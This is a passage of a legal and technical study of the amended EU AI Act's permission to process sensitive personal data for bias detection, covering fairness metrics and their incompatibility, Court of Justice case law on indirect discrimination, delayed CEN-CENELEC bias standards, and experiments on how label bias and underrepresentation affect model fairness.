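Article 4a(2) covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. In Recital 9, the European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, which can shut some groups out of public services without being high-risk. The developer of a large language model could also use sensitive personal data under Article 4a(2) to test its model for ethnic bias.

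The processing must again be strictly necessary, meet all six conditions, and concern the kinds of bias that Article 10 requires providers to look for.

This extension matters because some discrimination begins with the deployer. A retail chain that buys a CV-screening tool can now ask applicants about their ethnic origin and check whether its own threshold excludes a minority. However, Article 4a(2) does not oblige it to do so. If the chain checks and finds a disparity, it has evidence against itself, as it would if it reported a serious incident, and it does not breach this article by never checking. The employers most likely to find a disparity therefore have the least reason to look, though some employers will still check because they want to treat people fairly or to fix a problem before anyone sues.

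Under condition (d), the chain may not pass applicants' sensitive data to the software firm, even though only the firm can correct the model. The chain could send aggregate figures, such as the share of each ethnic group that passed, as long as nobody could identify individuals from them. The firm could see from these figures that a disparity exists, but they might not be detailed enough to find the cause.

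Article 4a(1) refers to the bias checks in Article 10, which on Meding's reading concern only the data used to develop a system. Article 4a(2) does not refer to those checks, but it does not cover providers of high-risk systems. If Meding is right, a deployer could use ethnicity data to investigate any biased result, while the provider that built the system could use such data only to examine its data sets. The legislature can hardly have wanted this, which is another reason to think that Article 10 lets a provider examine its model's results.

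Equality bodies, journalists and independent researchers are neither providers nor deployers when they investigate someone else's system, so they still need a different exception.

### "Necessary" or "strictly necessary"

The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025, in document COM(2025) 836. Its version was looser than both the original Act and the final text.

| | Original Article 10(5) | Commission proposal, 2025 | Final Article 4a |
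|---|---|---|---|
| Test for providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Test for deployers and other systems | Not covered | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
| Conditions for deployers and other systems | Not covered | Unclear, because the sentence was incomplete | All six |
| Duty on deployers and other systems to look for bias | Not covered | Not mentioned | Expressly none |

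On 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. They supported simpler rules but insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026). In *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, Pingen identifies the wider permission to use sensitive data as one of their central concerns.

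The two bodies did not oppose the extension. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, they wanted the words "strictly necessary" restored. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias posed a sufficiently serious risk, so that companies could not abuse it.

The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) also described the permission as applying "exceptionally and where strictly necessary" and restored the safeguards of Article 10(5). Finland commented that it could support this wording.

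The final text restores the strict necessity requirement in both paragraphs. It only partly meets the request about serious risks, because it lists the kinds of harm that count but does not specify how serious they must be.

The difference between "necessary" and "strictly necessary" may be small in court, since the Court of Justice generally allows limits on data protection only as far as they are strictly necessary. But a company's lawyers will usually decide whether using sensitive data is necessary by reading the article, and few of their decisions will reach a court. They could easily have taken the removal of "strictly" as a sign that the company could collect more.

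### Is Article 4a a legal basis of its own?

Meding describes Article 10(5) as a legal basis for processing personal data. Ruohonen, by contrast, writes that a provider must meet the six conditions and also choose a valid exception from the GDPR. The two views can be reconciled, because the GDPR's public-interest exception requires a law that permits the processing, and Article 4a is such a law. A provider would therefore rely on Article 4a and the public-interest exception together.

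The amended Act supports this reading. Recital 9 calls the permission a "legal basis" and links it to the public-interest exception. Article 2(7) states that the Act does not affect the GDPR, but makes this subject to Article 4a.

The rest of the GDPR still applies alongside Article 4a, however. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, any use of personal data also needs one of six ordinary grounds, such as a contract or a legal obligation. Ruohonen suggests that a provider checking for bias by age or sex could rely on its legal obligation to examine data for bias, and the same argument should work for ethnic origin. But that obligation does not apply yet, and Article 4a(2) does not create one.

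Without an obligation, a private company would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks and would have to show that the bias check forms part of those tasks. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS asked for clarity on how Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR interact, but neither Article 4a nor Recital 9 mentions Article 6. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the opinion referred to forthcoming joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, which could settle the point.

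### Where the data would come from

Article 4a allows companies to use sensitive data, but they still have to obtain it. Buying it is not realistic, because Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft Act gave data brokers no legal way to collect sensitive data for others, and condition (d) now forbids passing such data on.

The most obvious way to collect sensitive data is to ask people for it. A company that relies on Article 4a does not need consent as its legal ground, but making the question voluntary would still be wise, since people who feel forced to answer may lie.

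Voluntary answers can mislead too. Suppose a lender approves 48% of minority applicants and 60% of others, and asks about ethnic origin after its decision. Half of the approved minority applicants answer, but only a quarter of the rejected ones do. About 65% of the minority applicants who answer will have been approved. If other applicants are equally likely to answer whatever the outcome, the lender will wrongly conclude that it approves minority applicants more often than others. Asking before the decision avoids this error, but some applicants will then worry that their answer affects the result.

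A company could also misuse the data, for example by collecting data on religion for a bias check and later using them for advertising. Ruohonen concludes that this would break both the AI Act and the GDPR, but a ban does not stop every dishonest employee or data thief. Some people do not want a lender to know their religion, even if the lender never misuses the information.

However, the people whose privacy is at risk are often the same people an undetected bias would harm. How the two risks compare depends largely on how much data the company keeps and for how long. The case for keeping a temporary sample in a separate database seems fairly strong. The case for a permanent record of every customer's ethnic origin and religion is much weaker, because it would do far more damage if it leaked and would rarely be needed to measure a disparity.

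### Can proxies or synthetic data replace it?

A company could instead guess people's ethnic origin from their surnames or postcodes. This may not avoid the GDPR's ban, which covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, because a guess about a named person is arguably such data.

Guessing who belongs to a minority also distorts the measured bias. In an invented example, 50% of 1,000 minority applicants are approved, compared with 70% of 9,000 others. A surname test identifies 70% of the minority applicants as minority, but also 5% of the others.

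| | Minority applicants | Other applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as minority | 700 | 450 | 58% |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,550 | 69% |

The real gap is 20 percentage points, but the lender measures less than 12. It could correct for this if it knew how often the surname test was wrong, but to find that out it would need to know the true ethnic origin of some applicants. The correction would also fail if minority applicants with common majority surnames had different approval rates from the rest of the minority.

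A less intrusive method compares neighbourhoods using official population statistics, without classifying individuals. One Dutch audit managed without individual-level ethnicity data. But if a lender's loan approval rates are lower in areas with many minority residents, the lender still cannot tell whether it is rejecting the minority applicants or their neighbours.

Synthetic data work well for some tests of bias. A provider can give a hiring tool two invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores change. This shows whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether real minority applicants do worse because of their schools, addresses or career histories. To build synthetic applicants with realistic combinations of these features, someone needs data on real people that include their ethnic origin. Otherwise the test only reflects the developer's assumptions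 about the minority.

Proxies and synthetic data are therefore useful for a first check. They are poor evidence that a system has no ethnic disparity, so condition (a) should not prevent a careful provider from going on to use sensitive personal data.

### A lender checks its credit model

Suppose a lender has built its own credit model, which makes it both provider and deployer. It receives 40,000 applications a year and approves about 60% of them. It wants to know whether the model disadvantages an ethnic minority that makes up about 10% of its applicants. All the figures are invented.

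The lender starts with data it already has. Approval rates are lower in districts with a large minority population, but this does not show whether the rejected applicants belong to the minority. Invented applications do not help either, because the model does not use names and the lender does not know how the finances of real minority applicants differ from those of others. The lender records these attempts, which gives it a good argument under condition (a) and the explanation it needs under condition (f).

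It then calculates that it needs about 8,500 answers, including roughly 850 from the minority, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points with a standard statistical test. If 40% of applicants answer a voluntary question, the lender has to put the question to about 21,000 people, which takes a little over six months. Strict necessity suggests that it should then stop asking. If it stopped after one month, it would have invaded people's privacy for a result too uncertain to use.

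The lender asks the question on a separate form before it decides on the loan. To meet condition (b), it stores the answers under codes in a database that the credit model and the loan officers cannot access. Two analysts have access, and the system logs each time they use it, as condition (c) requires. Because of condition (d), an outside consultant who advises them sees only tables of totals.

The analysts find that the model approves 51% of minority applicants and 60% of others. They trace much of the gap to a feature that raises the scores of people who have lived at the same address for many years. When they replace it with a record of rent payments, the gap falls to three percentage points and the model predicts repayment just as well. They could have closed the remaining gap by setting a lower approval threshold for minority applicants, but Article 4a is no defence if that amounts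 to direct discrimination against other applicants.

It is debatable whether the lender has now "corrected" the bias, because a gap of three points remains. If the lender decides it can justify that gap, condition (e) requires it to delete the individual answers, though it may keep the totals and its written reasons. A year later it retrains the model on new loans, and it cannot use the old totals to check how the new version treats the minority. To find out, it would have to question another 21,000 applicants and explain again why no other data would do.

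## Fairness metrics, legal tests and technical standards

The lender in the last example had to decide whether a remaining gap of three percentage points between its approval rates was acceptable. It could also have measured how often it refused people in each group who would have repaid. Computer scientists have proposed many such fairness metrics, which compare a model's results across groups. EU equality law has its own test, which judges apply case by case. The AI Act does not choose a metric or set a limit, so providers are waiting for technical standards that give more detail.

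### Four common metrics

Suppose a hiring model assesses two groups of 100 applicants each. Group 1 contains 50 suitable people and group 2 contains 30. In each group, the model accepts 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable people.

| | Suitable, accepted (TP) | Suitable, rejected (FN) | Unsuitable, accepted (FP) | Unsuitable, rejected (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
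| Group 2 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 |

The abbreviations stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Each of the four metrics below requires something different to be equal across the groups.

| Metric | What must be equal | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the model accepts | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 45% | 31% |
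| Equal opportunity | Share of suitable people whom the model accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised error rates | The same share, and the share of unsuitable people whom the model accepts | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Share of accepted people who are suitable | TP / (TP + FP) | 89% | 77% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised error rates but fails the other two. All four have some appeal. A suitable applicant will care most about equal opportunity, because it makes her chance of acceptance independent of her group. A manager who reads the shortlist may care more about predictive parity, since without it accepted applicants from one group are more likely to be suitable than those from another.

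All of these metrics except demographic parity depend on knowing who is suitable, but a provider usually has only a label from someone's past judgement. Suppose 50 people in group 2 are suitable, but prejudiced managers recorded only 30 of them as suitable. The model accepts 24 of those 30 but only two of the other 20, because it treats them as unsuitable. It therefore accepts 52% of the suitable people in group 2, compared with 80% in group 1, while the equal opportunity metric still shows 80% for both. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call such metrics "bias preserving" in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021).

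Demographic parity shows a gap between groups even when the labels are wrong, but it cannot identify whether the gap comes from prejudice, a real difference between the groups, or both.

### Why one model cannot satisfy them all

The employer could try to correct group 2's results without changing group 1's. The table shows what happens if it gives group 2 the same selection rate as group 1, or the same share of suitable people among those accepted.

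| Change for group 2 | People accepted | Suitable people accepted | Unsuitable people accepted | Accepted people who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Match the selection rate | 45 | 100% | 21% | 67% |
| Match the share who are suitable | 27 | 80% | 4% | 89% |

The middle row is the best possible case because group 2 has only 30 suitable people, so an employer that accepts 45 from that group must accept at least 15 who are unsuitable. In the last row, predictive parity is achieved, but the gap in selection rates widens from 14 to 18 percentage points, and unsuitable people in group 2 have less than half the chance of being accepted that those in group 1 have.

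Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict is general in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of accepted people who are suitable. The following equation then holds for every group:

FP / (FP + TN) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TP / (TP + FN)

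For group 1, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 10%. For group 2, it is 0.43 × 0.29 × 0.8, also 10%. If the groups differ in *p* but have the same PPV and the same share of suitable people accepted, the left-hand side must differ. The only useful exception is a model that never accepts an unsuitable person.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted the scores to meet three conditions at once. The scores should be calibrated, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 70% are suitable. Suitable people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unsuitable people.

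The example shows why this fails. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of suitable people in each group. Call the average score of suitable people *x* and that of unsuitable people *y*. Then:

- in group 1, 50*x* + 50*y* = 50
- in group 2, 30*x* + 70*y* = 30

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the model must predict perfectly. If both groups had 50 suitable people, the two equations would be the same and many imperfect models would satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of suitable people.

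A better model can reduce some of the conflict, so these theorems do not show that any particular disparity is unavoidable. If the model accepted 95% of suitable people and 2% of unsuitable people, the gap in predictive value would fall from more than 11 percentage points to less than three. But the gap in selection rates would grow from 14 points to almost 19, because its selections would reflect the difference between the groups more closely. An employer therefore cannot rely on accuracy to equalise selection rates.

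### Metric shopping

Because the metrics conflict, a provider can often find one that makes its product look good. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". The vendor of the model above could truthfully advertise equal error rates without mentioning that the model accepts 45% of one group and 31% of the other.

A provider can also choose whether to express the same results as a difference or a ratio, and this choice can change which threshold seems fairer. In the earlier threshold example, raising the threshold cut the difference between men's and women's pass rates from nine percentage points to two, which makes the higher threshold seem fairer, but it also lowered the ratio of women's pass rate to men's, so it is less fair by that measure.

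The Act requires providers to define metrics before testing, but this only partly prevents them from choosing a metric that favours their model, because a provider with some experience will know in advance which one the model is likely to pass. Most providers of listed high-risk systems, including hiring and credit systems, assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to approve their choice of metric before the system is sold.

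### How the Court of Justice uses statistics

In indirect discrimination cases, statistics mainly help to show particular disadvantage rather than whether the employer can justify it. Judges have considerable freedom in how they interpret these statistics.

Courts have to choose whom to compare. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The Court of Justice compared the share of men who met this requirement with the share of women who did, which resembles demographic parity. In a hiring case, the comparison could cover everyone who applied or only people with the necessary qualifications. If a model accepts 45% of all applicants from one group and 31% from another, but 80% of the suitable people in both, the first comparison shows a disparity and the second does not.

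This choice also affects who has to prove what. If the court compares all applicants, a rejected member of group 2 can point to the gap, and the employer must then show that suitability explains it. If it compares only suitable applicants, the claimant must first find out who was suitable, which they can rarely do.

The Court has never set a minimum size for the disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement in 1985. The Court thought that this did not appear to be a "considerably smaller percentage" of women, but added that a smaller gap could also count if it was persistent and relatively constant. It left the decision to the British courts. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords found that the disparity was large enough, although the government won because it could justify the rule. The relative gap is larger when failure rates are compared, since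 women were 38% more likely than men to fail the requirement.

*CHEZ* (2015) suggests a lower threshold. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, but at a readable height in other districts. The Court held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or especially significant. But it also repeated the older formula, which describes a measure that disadvantages far more people with the protected characteristic than without it, so it is still unclear whether a gap of two or three percentage points would be enough.

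The figures must also be reliable. In *Enderby* (1993), about the pay of mostly female speech therapists, the Court told national judges to check whether the statistics "cover enough individuals" and whether they reflect chance or short-term effects. This resembles a test of statistical significance, but the Court did not specify a significance level.

A fixed cut-off does not meet this requirement. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* criticises fixed thresholds of this kind because they cause false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Suppose ten women from an ethnic minority apply to an employer, and each has a 45% chance of being accepted, the same as other applicants. The employer will accept three or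 fewer of them about 27% of the time by chance, and so fail the rule. With 10,000 people in each group, acceptance rates of 45% and 40% would pass, although a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The thesis proposes using different statistical tests for large and small groups, and having auditors state when a group is too small to support any conclusion. That would be more honest than reporting a pass, particularly for intersectional groups, but it would not help a woman in one of those groups.

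In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court held that a claimant can establish a presumption of discrimination without statistics that they cannot obtain, or can obtain only with difficulty. Rejected applicants rarely have access to a model's results, so this judgment may matter more to them than any metric.

No fairness metric can establish whether a gap in selection rates is legally justified. If the model in the example identifies suitable people well, the employer can argue that the gap results from choosing people who can do the job. The employer would still have to show that its measure of suitability is sound and that no less harmful method would work as well. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court held that "mere generalisations" were not enough to justify the two-year rule. A vendor's claim that its software improves hiring would probably be inadequate for the same reason.

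### Can a computer apply the legal test?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that tests for discrimination cannot be automated because judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how much disadvantage counts and what evidence to accept. In older cases, judges often relied on common sense, for instance that a ban on part-time staff would affect more women. Common sense is a poor guide to algorithms, which may disadvantage people through combinations of features that nobody would think of. But a company that programs a fixed threshold into its software would replace the judge's assessment with a rule that the law does not contain.

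They still consider statistics useful as evidence and propose a metric called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the accepted people with its share of the rejected people. In the example, group 2 makes up 41% of the accepted and 56% of the rejected, which is a disparity. The analyst then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Among suitable people, group 2 makes up 37.5% of both the accepted and the rejected, so the disparity disappears.

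The proposal still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide whether suitability is a legitimate basis for comparing people and whether the company has measured it properly. If the analyst instead compared people with the same previous salary, a disparity caused by the gender pay gap could also disappear from the results.

One possible reply is that software can leave the moral choice open. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020), for example, present an algorithm with an adjustable setting. At one end it keeps the original scores, and at the other it gives every group the same distribution of scores. A company or a regulator can choose a point in between. This makes the choice explicit but does not show which setting is lawful, and changing people's scores because of their group could itself be direct discrimination. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that legal problems remain.

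Providers cannot wait for a court to decide how to balance fairness metrics. Every model reflects some balance between the metrics, even if its developer never calculated them, and Article 10 will require providers to estimate in advance whether discrimination is likely. Flexible case law also has a drawback, since a company that cannot predict how a court will rule may do nothing.

Wachter and colleagues seem right that no calculation can establish whether discrimination is unlawful. Their argument is much weaker against automatic measurement. Software can calculate selection and error rates every week and alert someone when a gap appears, and people can then decide whether there is a good reason for it.

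### What the Act leaves to standards

The Act leaves details such as the choice of metrics largely to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may show compliance in another way. Most providers will probably follow them, because inventing a method and defending it to an authority is expensive and risky.

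The relevant bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is preparing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, and another on data quality, prEN 18284 ("pr" marks a draft).

prEN 18283 will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on the bias project by the German standards body DIN. The standard covers bias in any data that developers use to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithm design choices. That is broader than Meding's reading of Article 10, which includes only the data. Meding argues that standards writers must stay within the Act and cannot necessarily require tests that it leaves out. But the broader scope seems defensible because Article 9 covers risks from design.

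More worryingly, DIN's summary refers to bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. An employer might specify a model that predicts punctuality and accept any resulting ethnic disparity as a side effect. Under EU equality law, it does not matter whether the employer wanted the disparity. The summary also places this bias "in the context of the AI Act", which may restore the legal meaning, but the final text should make clear that a provider cannot exclude a bias merely by writing it into the specification.

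James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for both drafts, outlined their contents in his June 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The bias draft then had sections on how bias appears, how to manage and assess it, and how to reduce it or its impact in raw data and in annotations such as labels. The working group still wanted help with the section on measures of bias (Davenport, 2025). That section could settle which metrics providers should use, though the group may have changed the draft since.

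The data draft covers a data set from planning to retirement. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for the committee, describes metrics and methods for checking whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Davenport's outline also included the independence of testing data. This could help with the CV-screening firm, which tested its model on more of the same prejudiced decisions, but only if the standard requires more than different records from the same source.

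Neither draft was going to explain when a provider may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Davenport's slides give two reasons for leaving out the old Article 10(5), now Article 4a. The article permits this use but does not require it, and the committee did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". A lender that wants to ask applicants about their ethnic origin will therefore need guidance from data protection authorities.

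### How late standards delayed the Act

In April 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee expected to send its drafts out for public consultation one after another that summer, but anticipated delays. By October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. ETUC reported in November that drafts could also skip the formal vote if the vote at the end of the consultation was positive.

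The drafts on bias and data quality were still behind. Their working group reviewed both at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. According to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, both were with the Commission on 10 July and consultation was expected in September. DIN's page lists a draft edition of the bias standard for November 2026, but DIN had already announced that date in May, so the listing is weak evidence that the consultation opened. In early December 2026, both documents are still drafts, and following them gives providers no presumption of compliance.

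This delay in the standards was a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Danish Standards explains that the legislature wanted companies to have standards, guidelines and common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) before those duties apply. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that this support was available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the bias standard is not ready.

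The committee's first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers providers' internal quality management, not the measurement of bias. Its consultation closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reported that the draft drew 1,288 comments and at first failed to win enough support from the national members. They later approved a revised version, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). If the bias standard's consultation did open in November, lasted three months and was followed by citation at the same pace, providers of hiring tools would receive the standard in about November 2027, a few weeks before their duties begin, so they would have to design and test most of their systems without it.

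### Should standards bodies decide?

Critics object that engineers and company experts would settle questions that belong to legislatures and courts. If a standard treated a gap of five percentage points as acceptable, for example, its drafters would in effect decide how much disadvantage a minority has to tolerate. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, groups the problems under feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Existing international work is of limited help because the main document on treating unwanted bias is a technical specification, not a full standard.

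The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. Work on the drafts is confidential, according to ETUC's newsletter. In September 2025, after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, began investigating how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. The complaint was partly that standards bodies do not have to publish information about the individuals involved (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

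The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, accepts a role for standards. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, however, it insists that they remain technical tools that support legislation and do not regulate workers' rights. It also calls for more participation by trade unions and civil society, with funding to make this possible. Without that funding, large companies can more easily afford than these groups to send experts to years of meetings.

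Defenders of harmonised standards can point to several checks. The Commission reviews the drafts and can refuse to cite a standard. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it required the Commission to give the public access to standards on toy safety. Equality law also applies, so an employer whose hiring tool met every clause of EN 18283 could still lose a discrimination case.

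That last point is legally correct but somewhat too comforting. Few victims complain, so nobody will ever apply the stricter test to most systems. Meding warns of a "false sense of safety", and an employer that sees a certificate of compliance may well stop looking for problems. A judge might also treat a standard's tolerance as a sign of what is normal, even though the standard has no legal force in the case.

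But without a standard, each provider would choose its own metric in private, which is even less democratic and makes metric shopping easier. The objection therefore applies mainly to what the standard requires. Engineers are well placed to decide how to calculate an error rate, how many records a test needs and how to report uncertainty, but they have no special authority to decide which disparity is fair. A standard could require providers to publish selection rates, error rates and predictive values for each relevant group, at the thresholds their customers are likely to use, and to explain any substantial gap. Courts and employers would then have better evidence and would still decide for themselves. If the EU also wants a numerical limit, the Commission could set one through common specifications and would at least be politically accountable for it.

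## Experiments on biased data and model design

Scholars disagree about how much algorithmic discrimination comes from data and how much from design. Researchers cannot easily settle this by studying systems on the market, because a vendor's data and design usually change together. In an experiment, they can change one and hold the other fixed.

### Removing people and changing labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effects of underrepresentation and label bias separately. They used seven public data sets, one of them with two characteristics, which gave eight pairings of data set and characteristic. In each pairing they compared a historically advantaged group with a disadvantaged one.

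To create underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they switched 20%, 80% or all of the group's favourable labels, such as "high income", to unfavourable ones. They changed only the training and validation data, not the test data. The models never received the characteristic itself as an input.

Each model was trained ten times. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with the favourable label to whom the model correctly gives that label. In the two medical data sets, the favourable label means that the patient has the condition, since a correct diagnosis gives access to treatment.

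| Data and characteristic | Original data | 80% of group removed | All of group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (violence in a community), ethnicity | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
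| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German (credit risk), age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

The contrast between removing women from the training data and changing their labels is clearest in the Adult census data, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. With the original data, it recognised 61% of high-earning men and 53% of high-earning women. Removing 80% of the women hardly changed these figures, and removing all of them lowered the women's rate to 41%. Changing the labels of just one in five high-earning women lowered it about as much, to 40%. With all their labels changed, the model recognised 5% of high-earning women and 60% of high-earning men.

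A neural network for detecting disease in chest X-rays gave similar results. It originally detected disease in 46% of the affected men and 44% of the affected women. The rate for women fell to 39% when the training data included no women, and to 3% when all the women's labels were changed.

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two pairings, sex in the Adult data and sex in the X-rays. For marital status, it narrowed the gap. Changing just 20% of the labels significantly widened the gap in four of the eight pairings.

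However, the gap between groups can narrow because a model gets worse for both. In the Compas data on American defendants, changing all the labels reduced the gap from 17 points to 15. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model then recognised only 22% of those who were white, down from 85%, and 7% of those who were Black, down from 68%. A second type of model recognised no such defendants in either group, so its gap was zero.

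### Why a few wrong labels do so much harm

Part of the explanation is that a model has to turn probabilities into decisions. For example, if 100 women have records that look the same to the model and 55 of them have a high income, a model that predicts the more likely outcome classifies all 100 as high earners. Removing 80 of the women at random leaves about 11 high earners among the remaining 20, so the prediction stays the same. But changing the labels of 11 of the 55 high earners to "low" leaves only 44 of the 100 records with a "high" label, so the model classifies all 100 women as low earners.

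Most groups of similar people are not this close to the boundary, so the overall effect is smaller. The model must also be able to distinguish the women's records from the men's. If 200 men had the same profile as these women, and 110 of them had a high income, 154 of the 300 records would have a "high" label, just over half, so the model would still classify everyone as a high earner.

Ceccon and colleagues found this pattern. They trained a second model to predict each person's characteristic from the other features, and scored it from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and almost 1 for sex in the chest X-rays, where label bias did great harm to women and little to men. It was 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, which contains more recent US census data. There, changing all the minority's labels lowered the true positive rate for both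 groups, from 79% to 66% for the minority and from 83% to 75% for white people.

When the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one, label bias had less effect on the gap. This supports removing proxies as a remedy, but doing so does not correct the labels. The Folktables figures suggest that when a model cannot distinguish the groups, some of the harm from wrong labels spreads to other people.

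Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, recommend almost the opposite approach, which is to start with every variable that might be relevant, including sensitive ones. They argue that removing variables leaves proxies behind and can hide patterns that matter for minorities. Their mathematical argument assumes that the training data represent reality as completely as possible, which is not the case when labels are biased. The two positions are therefore compatible, because dropping a proxy can help when the labels are biased and do harm when they are sound. Providers often do not know whether their labels are biased.

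### When adding people does not help

A provider that finds too few women in its data will try to collect more records from them. Ceccon and colleagues tested whether this helps when some of those records have biased labels. They changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then compared a model trained on all of the group's records with one trained on none of them.

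In six of the eight pairings, the gap was smaller when Ceccon and colleagues left the group out. They conclude that omitting a group completely may sometimes be better than including it with biased labels. For example, a model trained only on data about men applies what it has learned about men to women, which can be less harmful than learning from prejudiced records about women.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. In the Crime data, leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 11 points, but the standard deviation was 17 points. Only the result for marital status, a narrowing of 13 points, was large relative to its standard deviation of 6, and that gap had also narrowed when all the labels were correct. The figures better support the more modest claim that adding people with biased labels often brings no improvement. For sex in the Adult data, including women narrowed the gap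 by 13 points when their labels were accurate, but widened it by only one point when a fifth of the favourable labels were wrong.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a Data Bias Profile, a short set of measurements that a provider could publish with its data. The first is the difference between the two groups' shares of the data. The second is a score for how well other features predict the characteristic, which shows how strong the proxies are. The third is meant to detect label bias. It compares, between the groups, how reliably a model ranks people with a favourable label above people without one. If many of the women's labels are wrong, the model will rank women less reliably.

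When the researchers introduced one kind of bias, the measure for that kind generally rose and the other two stayed fairly flat. The main exception was Compas, where the third measure barely changed when they introduced label bias.

The profile can correct a first impression based only on representation. In the Folktables data, the gap in true positive rates was only five points, and removing the minority entirely did not change it. A provider that looked only at representation would still worry most about this data set, because white people make up 89% of it, the most unequal representation of the eight pairings.

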